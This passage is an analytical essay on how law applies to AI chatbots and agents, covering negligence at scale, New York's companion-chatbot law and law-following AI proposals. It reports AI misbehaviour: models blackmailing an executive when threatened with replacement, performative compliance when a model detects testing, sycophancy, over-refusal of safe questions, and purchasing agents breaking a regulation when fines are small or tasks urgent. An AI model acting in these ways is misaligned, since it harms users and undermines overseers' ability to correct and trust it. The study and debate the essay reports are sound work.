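A friend has to sleep, go to work and see other people. Imagine a girl who talks to a friend once a week and has 20 separate conversations a day with a chatbot. Each conversation, with either of them, has a one-in-10,000 chance of going dangerously wrong. Over a year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5% for the friend. For the chatbot it is

1 − (0.9999)^7,300 ≈ 52%

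The girl is about a hundred times as likely to have a dangerous conversation with the chatbot as with the friend, even though the chatbot is no more careless.

This calculation treats the conversations as independent, but in practice a conversation can go wrong because of what came before it. OpenAI says its models stayed over 95% reliable on long conversations it chose because they were likely to cause failures, so that result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

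Many teenagers use chatbots regularly, though few talk to one 20 times a day. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 52% of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI companions at least a few times a month. In a RAND study, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This group partly overlaps with users who show signs of planning suicide.

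Constant availability can also save someone who has nobody else to talk to at three in the morning. The human-speaker test can treat the earlier conversations as part of the setting, but the imagined speaker would then be a friend who is awake at all hours and never needs anything in return. Nobody has a friend like that, so the law has no settled rules for one.

### Knowledge of the overall risk

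Neither the pharmacist nor the company knows which conversations will lead to injury, but the company can be practically certain that some of its conversations will. Practical certainty satisfies the mental element of knowledge, so does a company knowingly injure people whenever it answers enough questions?

The law professor Kenneth Simons calls this kind of awareness statistical knowledge, and courts generally don't treat it as intent. A contractor who starts a huge tunnel may be nearly certain that a worker will die, but he isn't a murderer if one does. The American Law Institute's third restatement of tort law would apply the rule on practical certainty only to harm to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one area. A group of more than a billion users is too large to qualify. The limit is sensible, because without it even the maker of the world's safest car would count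 as injuring people deliberately once it had sold enough cars.

Statistical knowledge can still make it reckless to do nothing. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence showed that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had decided against inexpensive improvements. Similarly, no friend or therapist could have produced OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. A court should focus more on what OpenAI did after counting these users than on the fact that it counted them.

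A company can also know how many users are at risk without knowing who they are. Suppose software correctly classifies 99% of users who are planning suicide and 99% of those who are not. Among 1.2 billion users, it would flag about 1.78 million of the 1.8 million at risk, along with nearly 12 million who are not. Only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. Showing all of them a helpline number would do little harm, but sending police to all their homes would be disastrous.

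### The negligence formula

American lawyers often express this trade-off with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution even though

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, *B* has to be less than the part it prevents. Judges seldom have real numbers to put in, but invented ones show how scale matters.

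Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations about medicine, and one in ten of those answers leads to an injury that costs $50,000. The expected harm per conversation is 1/100,000 × $50,000, or 50 cents. The company could pay a pharmacist $10 per answer to check every answer, which would prevent all the injuries, or spend $5 million on retraining the model, which would prevent half.

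| | One conversation | 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $0.50 | $50 million |
| Pharmacist checks every answer | Costs $10 to save $0.50, so not due | Costs $1 billion to save $50 million, so not due |
| Company retrains the model | Costs $5 million to save $0.25, so not due | Costs $5 million to save $25 million, so due |

Scale doesn't affect whether the pharmacist's checks are worthwhile, because their cost grows as fast as the harm they prevent. Retraining becomes more worthwhile as the number of users grows, because the company pays for it once and every user benefits. No person would spend $5 million to improve one answer, so the imagined speaker can't be careless for failing to do it. A court that considers only one reply will therefore tend to overlook the precautions that matter most.

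The burden has to include what users lose. If the retrained model refused to discuss stopping any medicine, some patients with a dangerous rash from lamotrigine would keep taking the drug. If that caused 600 injuries at $50,000 each, it would bring the true cost of the retraining to $35 million, and the company would be right not to retrain the model that way.

### Which comparison is fair?

A good correction also reaches every user at once. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 safeguards and model update reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. Retraining a country's counsellors so thoroughly would take years. But OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.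 A bad change can spread just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

A chatbot can also be safer per conversation than the people it replaces and still produce more unlawful sentences. Suppose pharmacists have 100 million conversations a year and make three dangerous errors in every 10,000 conversations, for a total of 30,000 errors. A chatbot makes one in every 10,000, but because it is free and always available, people have 400 million conversations with it, and it makes 40,000 errors.

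The total number of errors is a poor basis for condemning the chatbot, since any popular service will make many. The error rate is a better basis, but it doesn't account for what people would have done without the chatbot. In the original 100 million conversations, the chatbot makes 20,000 fewer errors than the pharmacists did. The other 300 million add 30,000 errors, along with whatever good the correct answers did. A regulator deciding whether to allow the chatbot therefore needs to know whether the people in those additional conversations would otherwise have used a search engine, asked a friend or done nothing.

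None of this should matter much when a patient sues. A bus company with an excellent safety record still has to pay when one of its drivers carelessly hits a cyclist. Outperforming the pharmacists also shouldn't be enough to show that the company behind the chatbot took reasonable care. If a $5 million fix would prevent half of the chatbot's errors at no cost to users, the formula requires it, however many errors people make. Abbott's proposal to hold AI to the standard of a reasonable person is weak here because it could let a company ignore cheap improvements once its system was better than that person.

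### New York's companion-chatbot law

Legislators can also respond to scale by forbidding a machine to say what a person may lawfully say. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless only when people do them, and New York has now legislated on that basis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B/A10379C on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to users under 18.

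State Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored the bill and also wrote the one on chatbots that impersonate professionals. Her new law covers far more than companion apps. According to the New York State Senate's text, it applies to any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which probably includes ChatGPT. It exempts customer-service bots and research tools if they can't respond on other subjects.

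The table compares some of the banned features with the law for an American adult who did the same thing to a 15-year-old.

| Banned feature | If an adult did it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Lawful, and true |
| Stating or implying a personal relationship with the user | Usually lawful |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Lawful |
| Presenting outputs as its own opinions | Lawful |
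| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | Lawful, and often kind |
| Using personal or health information the user gave more than 12 hours earlier | Usually lawful; a friend would be expected to remember |
| Encouraging secrecy about their conversations, or isolation | Usually lawful, but possible evidence of grooming |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide | A crime in some states, depending on the words and intent |
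| Sexually explicit material | Often a crime |

The human-speaker test could have produced the last two rules, at least in part, but not the first. A chatbot's statement to a child that it is a real person is false. The same statement from a person would be true, so the comparison removes the reason for the rule. A closer match is a 40-year-old man who tells a child that he is 15, but that lie is not usually a crime unless he tells it for an unlawful purpose, such as sexual abuse.

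The test can't produce a ban on simulated friendship either, because adults may lawfully befriend children. One adult can befriend only a few, and their parents can find out who he is. A company can simulate friendship with millions of children at any hour and may earn more the longer they stay. These are reasons for a stricter rule, but a single friendly message wouldn't reveal them because they concern the company and its system. The law uses the rules for people only as a floor. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Alex Bores, who carried the bill in the Assembly, described it as "raising the floor yet again".

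Some of the rules may prevent good conversations. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he has thought about suicide, and on Wednesday he asks how to say goodbye to his friends. A school counsellor would connect the two remarks. On its face, the 12-hour rule forbids the chatbot from using what he said on Monday, because it concerns his mental health. The rule on unprompted emotional questions might also stop it from asking whether he is all right, if a court decided that the question was not a direct response to his request. The statute has no express exception for safety, and the attorney general should use her rulemaking power to clarify that such questions are allowed.

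The law also applies to each output, so volume is a problem here too. A feature is unsafe if it generates forbidden content "at any point" in an interaction, and the attorney general may seek up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose a company's chatbot has 10 million conversations with minors and flatters the user in one in 10,000. If each instance counts as a violation, the company faces up to $25 million in penalties even though the chatbot followed the rule in 99.99% of conversations.

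California took a different approach in September. Levy reports that its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. This is closer to applying the negligence formula to the whole system. This approach deals better with rare errors, though an auditor can approve a system whose good average hides serious harm to a few children. For the worst outputs, such as help with suicide, New York's flat ban makes more sense.

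### The free-speech objection

Critics object that states should not decide how friendly a machine may be. Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in March that bans on AI companions for minors restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. His colleague Jung adds in *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* that minors have their own First Amendment right to receive what chatbots generate. New York's law doesn't ban minors from using chatbots altogether, but many of its rules do depend on content, because nobody can tell whether a reply contains flattery or an opinion without reading it.

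Their best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The studies California cited showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. New York would need better evidence that compliments or simulated friendship harm teenagers, and the survey figures on how many teenagers use companions don't provide it.

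Vagueness is a related objection. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill in June, partly because it might deprive young people of tutoring and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate them. CCIA also wanted the rules to stop at age 13, so that a 16-year-old could research a school project freely. The draft it criticised banned putting flattery ahead of a user's safety, but the enacted version bans all flattery, so a chatbot may be breaking the law if it tells a girl that her mediocre poem is wonderful.

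The ban also affects adults. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) explains that it extends to any user whose age the company hasn't confirmed, so an adult who wants a chatbot to play a human character must submit to an age check. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, written about an earlier New York bill, notes that courts have blocked several state laws with similar requirements for social media. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for sexual material in *Paxton*, but a friendly conversation is very different from pornography.

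The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* replies that a government may restrict a digital product or service if it may restrict the real-world counterpart. This principle is close to the human-speaker test and has the same limits. It supports the ban on sexual material, but no state could forbid adults to praise teenagers or give them opinions. To stop chatbots from doing so, New York needs an argument that applies specifically to machines.

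Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that a judge refused in August to block California's law against addictive social-media feeds for minors, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech. That reasoning may partly apply to a companion chatbot, which also adapts to its user. But a feed mostly arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes new sentences, so a judge could accept the California ruling and still protect the chatbot's output.

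The ban on claiming to be human is the easiest part of New York's law to defend, because it stops a company from deceiving children about its own product and leaves the chatbot free to discuss any subject. The bans on flattery and opinions are the hardest to defend, because they cover ordinary conversation and the evidence of harm is thinner. Under the statute, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a chatbot might again be allowed to praise a girl's poem but still have to disclose that it is a machine.

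## The test as a rule for building AI

The First Amendment limits the rules New York can impose on chatbots, but it doesn't stop a developer from setting stricter rules for its own. A developer can therefore use the human-speaker test as a design standard before its chatbot has harmed anybody.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to his former partner. He has already mentioned that she blocked his number and told him never to contact her again. He wants a message that will persuade her to meet him, and he plans to send it from a new account. In England, a friend who knew all this and wrote the message for him could share his guilt if it formed part of a course of harassment. The developer can use that verdict at four stages:

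1. Written rules. The developer tells the model, in a document that guides its training, not to produce words that a person could not lawfully produce in the same situation.
2. Training examples. Staff or another model compare two replies, one containing the message and one declining to write it, and training makes the second kind more likely.
3. Output checks. A separate program reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that fail the test.
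4. Evaluations. Before release, the developer runs many similar conversations and counts how often the model writes the message.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a model can cost much more than changing its instructions or filters, and that some methods adapt faster to changes in the law. A sensible developer would probably train the model on stable rules, such as those against threats, and use instructions or a filter for rules that change often.

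A design rule also avoids the liability rule's problem with intent. A developer doesn't have to decide whether anyone deserves punishment, as a jury does, only what the model should write. It can train the model to decline the man's request without settling whether a model can intend to harass anyone.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for building legal compliance into AI. They focus more on agents, which act through a computer as an employee would, than on chatbots that only produce text. They fear a market for "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users loyally and break the law whenever it helps and they are unlikely to get caught. A law-following agent would serve its user just as loyally within the law but refuse to break it.

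They think the case is strongest in government. An official who orders illegal surveillance needs people to carry it out, and some may refuse because they fear prison or have a conscience. An AI agent trained only to obey has neither reason to refuse. Lawsuits are also a weaker check on governments than on companies, because officials often have immunity.

The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's acts as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without having to give it any rights. The law already does roughly the reverse for infants, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that we blame a stabbing on the person who did it, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, we could reasonably require it to do so. They acknowledge that the main historical precedent for duties without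 rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

If legislators adopted this idea, a statement that would be unlawful from a person could also be unlawful from a machine. But courts could not punish the agent, since it has no money of its own and cannot go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore also require developers and users to make sure that their agents follow the law. This duty would probably have most of the effect, because people can respond to fines and lawsuits.

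They have not settled which laws an agent should follow. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and they care much more about murder than jaywalking. They would also consider letting agents take some legal risks. Their list would presumably cover threats and fraud, but it is less clear whether it would cover licensing laws, which forbid a lot of useful advice.

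When the law is uncertain, an agent could predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an act lawful. But some rules that bind governments hardly ever reach a court. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, one eccentric judge could change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest giving such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

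O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate how to handle the mental element with a Model Penal Code crime that forbids making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A person is guilty only if they knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. Even if an AI cannot know anything, it can comply by never making false statements to obtain someone's property. They suggest calling the AI's version "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk showing that it has no mental element.

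This works well for fraud because honest businesses don't need false sales claims. It works less well when the mental element separates a crime from ordinary speech. Without the intent requirement, the English offence of encouraging serious self-harm would cover any act capable of encouraging it, possibly including a bleak poem. O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose asking whether a reasonable person with the AI's information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. This test is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for liability, and it would usually permit the poem.

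Models may be able to apply such a standard. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a study of how people and language models judge carelessness. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to what it cost or how well it worked. This is encouraging for predicting a jury's verdict, but less so for finding the precautions that Learned Hand's formula would require.

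### Whether the training would last

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the proposal is legally feasible but doubts that it is technically feasible. Spanish law already recognises entities that are not legal persons, such as investment funds, which have their own tax numbers and assets and can be sued or fined. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. A regulator could likewise license an AI agent, take fines from money set aside for it, and withdraw the licence if it kept breaking the law.

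The comparison with an investment fund shows how an agent's victims could be paid, but it doesn't show that fines would deter the agent. A fund has human managers who worry about the regulator. If a regulator took money from an agent's account, the agent might not change its behavior until its developer retrained it.

The technical criticism relies largely on experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and gave them harmless goals, then threatened to replace them or gave the company a conflicting goal. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Instructions forbidding such behavior made it less common but did not eliminate it. The experiments show that a model can mention a rule in its reasoning and then break it. They don't measure how often agents do harmful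 things at work, because the scenarios were contrived and the models are now old.

Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law when it detects a test and stops when it thinks nobody is checking. A certificate issued before release would be weak evidence against this, so developers would also have to monitor the model in use and test it again whenever they gave it new tools or more independence.

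Recognising obvious illegality seems to be the easier part. In one study that Hernandez Delgado cites, researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. But the prompts were blatant, and a user who wants illegal help will usually disguise the request or spread it over several messages.

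Another objection is that a model could obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. If the rule forbids messages to anyone who has blocked the user, the man could ask for an open letter to post where his former partner will read it. A model that follows the spirit of the law would refuse, but it must first judge what the rule is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that relying on law was supposed to avoid. That is partly right, though statutes and past decisions narrow the disagreement. People who disagree about most moral questions can still agree that a law against harassment protects someone who has asked to be left alone.

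### Laws written for people

Kolt and colleagues describe several ways to use law in designing AI. In one, an AI would follow the rules that would apply to a human actor, whether or not those rules legally apply to the AI. This approach uses the human-speaker test as a design standard and extends it from words to actions. They call legal compliance a "lower bound", so they are using the test as a minimum requirement.

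They also doubt that laws written for people will always suit AI, because of the speed and scale at which it can act. For example, many trading agents could learn to get around safeguards designed to stop people from manipulating markets. A model could obey every existing rule and still do harm that legislators never had reason to consider.

Strict obedience to the law can also be worse than the way people normally behave. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. Legislators also often write laws expecting only partial enforcement. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced privacy rules effects that legislators never intended. German prosecutors usually pursue an insult only if the victim complains, so most insults have no legal consequences. A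 chatbot that refused to help with any insult would be stricter than the German legal system.

Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI would not comply with laws supporting genocide or slavery, but they find other cases, such as tax laws that harm a powerless minority, much harder. The problem is practical for chatbots because some countries punish criticism of the government. If a developer treats local law as a minimum in those countries, its chatbot will have to withhold true statements. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible limit. That would help with censorship, but the developer would then have to decide which laws deserve to be obeyed, and one of the main reasons for using law was to take such decisions away from companies.

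The workshop participants also discussed whether human behaviour sets too low a standard. Under one proposal, an AI would act unreasonably if it caused injury more often than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same activity. The standard would rise as AI improved but, like Abbott's, it could excuse a developer for ignoring a cheap improvement.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

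Two leading developers have published rules that combine law with other human comparisons. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, requires models to "comply with applicable laws", which includes not producing illegal content. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this among the platform rules, which rank above instructions from users and from businesses that build on the model.

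OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm and keep its "license to operate". The last aim gives it a commercial reason to care about the law. The company also wants models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. A rule a model can look up suits this approach better than an instruction to do what is right.

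Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The 2023 version borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the new one does not incorporate such texts. Under the new constitution, Claude should often consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from that person. For example, Claude often can't check whom it is talking to, and its copies make the same mistakes.

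| What the document appeals to | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Models must comply with applicable laws | Claude must not help a business act illegally against its own users; the rule of law is also one of many values to weigh |
| Professional standards | The February 2025 version tells models to give useful medical and legal information but not regulated advice | Claude should consider what a conscientious professional would do |
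| Another human comparison | A thoughtful colleague | A trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing |
| A standard stricter than the law for people | Models should not flatter users | Claude should not tell even white lies |

The last row lists things the human-speaker test would allow. A friend may lawfully say that he loves a terrible present or that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. If a developer asked only whether a reply was unlawful, its chatbot could say both.

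A professional standard can also be more permissive than the law. For example, a conscientious lawyer would tell a tenant how to answer an eviction claim, although an unlicensed neighbour is not allowed to. The Model Spec's line between information and regulated advice follows licensing law closely, so a model following it may withhold some of this help. The constitution's question allows more of it. Which standard is stricter depends on the request.

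The two approaches probably lead to the same result for the man who wants to write to his former partner. A decent professional would decline to help him, and a friend who helped could be breaking the law. The results would differ if she had only seemed cold the last time they spoke. Writing to her once would then be lawful, but a good counsellor might advise him to wait.

A lawyer can look up a statute and the cases that interpret it, but people outside Anthropic can only argue about what a conscientious professional would do. Kolt and colleagues criticise developers for writing rules of this kind with little public input, and prefer law partly because democratic institutions make it. But Anthropic's constitution treats conscience and professional culture as a safeguard in case the law permits something terrible or gets worse. A developer needs both law and conscience, because democratically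 made laws can still be bad and a company lacks public authority even when it means well.

### Missing facts, borders and fiction

A friend would probably know about the man's break-up, but a chatbot has only what he tells it and what it can retrieve from earlier conversations. If he starts a new chat and leaves out the blocked number, the request looks harmless. The developer could make the model refuse to write any message to a former partner, but that would also stop people from using it to apologise or arrange childcare. Asking him whether his former partner wants to hear from him would be better, although he might lie.

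Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the best policy for the whole group. If 1,000 people ask for help with a polite note to a former partner and mention nothing worrying, the model should probably help, but it should probably refuse if they all mention that the partner has blocked them. The human-speaker test doesn't lead to this method because it applies to one conversation at a time.

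A model that guesses at missing facts may also discriminate. The workshop report gives the example of a model that learns that men commit more violent crimes than women and then refuses a man help it would give a woman. In this case, it might help a woman write to her former boyfriend but refuse to help the man, even though neither had mentioned being blocked. Discrimination law may forbid this, so a model that tries too hard to prevent crime could violate it.

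Another difficulty is deciding which jurisdiction's law applies. The man may be in Boston, his former partner in Berlin, and the developer in California. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the choice could depend on the location of the user, the developer, the servers or the people affected. They also suggest that models could consult a regularly updated database of local law. The database would help only after the developer had decided whose law applies, and a user can hide his location.

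Applying the strictest law everywhere would be simple, but it would let the most repressive government decide what everyone may read. Conflicts between national laws matter less for serious wrongs such as death threats, which are crimes almost everywhere. A developer could apply one worldwide rule to those and adjust for location in areas where laws differ more, such as insults and professional licensing.

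Fiction is harder because the same threats can be lawful in a novel and criminal in a letter. A stalker could claim to be writing a novel and then copy the letter into an email. A filter that looked only for threatening words would block legitimate crime fiction, but one that accepted every mention of a novel would be easy to evade. A real name or address would be a reason for suspicion, as would a request to remove everything except the letter. With an agent, the developer could also add a check before anything is sent, so that the agent drafts the stalker's letter for a chapter but refuses to email it to a real woman.

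### One unlawful output in 10,000

Suppose one output in 10,000 is unlawful, and a checker catches 99% of the unlawful outputs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the results for a million outputs.

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, so about 99 of every 100 are false. This is because true cases are rare, as they are for the software that looks for users at risk of suicide.

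Whether this is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flags. Blocking every flagged output would stop 9,999 lawful replies to prevent 99 unlawful ones. That may be worthwhile if the unlawful replies help people kill themselves, but it would be absurd if they were mild insults. Having people review each flag for two minutes would take about 340 hours per million outputs.

A second checker that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would confirm about 98 of the unlawful outputs and only 100 of the lawful ones, so roughly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But two copies of the same model would share many mistakes, so the second would help much less. The developer would do better to use a different kind of checker or to look at different evidence, such as the whole conversation instead of the last reply.

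Rare failures are also hard to find before release. If one output in 10,000 is unlawful, a test of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of containing none. The developer would need to test about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones. Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic research showing that small changes in how someone frames a task can make a rare behaviour much more common.

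### Thirty questions about suicide

In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues tested how three chatbots handled questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 hypothetical questions on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, by the risk that someone might use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

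None of the chatbots directly answered any of the very-high-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. The results were much less consistent for questions between these extremes. ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini was more cautious, but it also often declined to answer questions that the clinicians considered safe.

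These figures measure agreement with clinicians and don't show how many replies were unlawful. An encyclopedia may lawfully contain facts that a good clinician would not give to a patient in crisis, so a chatbot could pass the human-speaker test and still do badly in the study. The study also tested single questions, while the families suing OpenAI describe conversations that lasted months. A chatbot that handles one question well may behave differently after hundreds of messages from someone who has come to rely on it.

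### Why agents break rules

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each model had to choose one of five suppliers for an order of toner cartridges. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The models' instructions told them to keep costs down and also mentioned an environmental regulation.

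The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the size and likelihood of the fine. They ran each combination 25 times and counted a model as complying if it chose a certified supplier. When the instructions said the regulation required certified suppliers but mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The other two complied 96% and 83% of the time.

Mentioning a small fine made several models less compliant. When the instructions added that a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so risking the fine cost less on average. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after a fine was introduced,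 apparently because they treated it as a price.

Average compliance across all the wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages overstate how often the models broke the rule. In a third of the combinations, the instructions said that using certified suppliers was "not mandatory", so a person who bought the cheaper toner would have done nothing unlawful. In another third, the wording the researchers quote mentioned a regulation on purchases over $1,000 without saying what it required. The results for the clear command are much better evidence of whether a model follows the law.

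The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. With the vague wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once the user said the purchase was urgent. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that companies can download and run themselves, fell from at least 84% without the deadline to 9% with it. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what users asked returned only Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%. Telling models that another company had been fined worked better for some of them. In a version of the test without a deadline, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

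In 96% of the 6,743 violations the researchers classified, the model mentioned the regulation before recommending an uncertified supplier, so a person reading the explanations could have caught most of the violations. But the researchers tested only one kind of purchase, and the models are older than today's leading ones, so the results may not apply to other tasks or newer systems.

They recommend that companies state regulations as commands, send urgent requests to a person, and avoid telling the more calculating models how large the fine is. The last suggestion may be useful, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem. A model that obeys a regulation only until it learns that breaking it is cheap is behaving like one of O'Keefe's henchmen, and it may well learn the size of the fine elsewhere.
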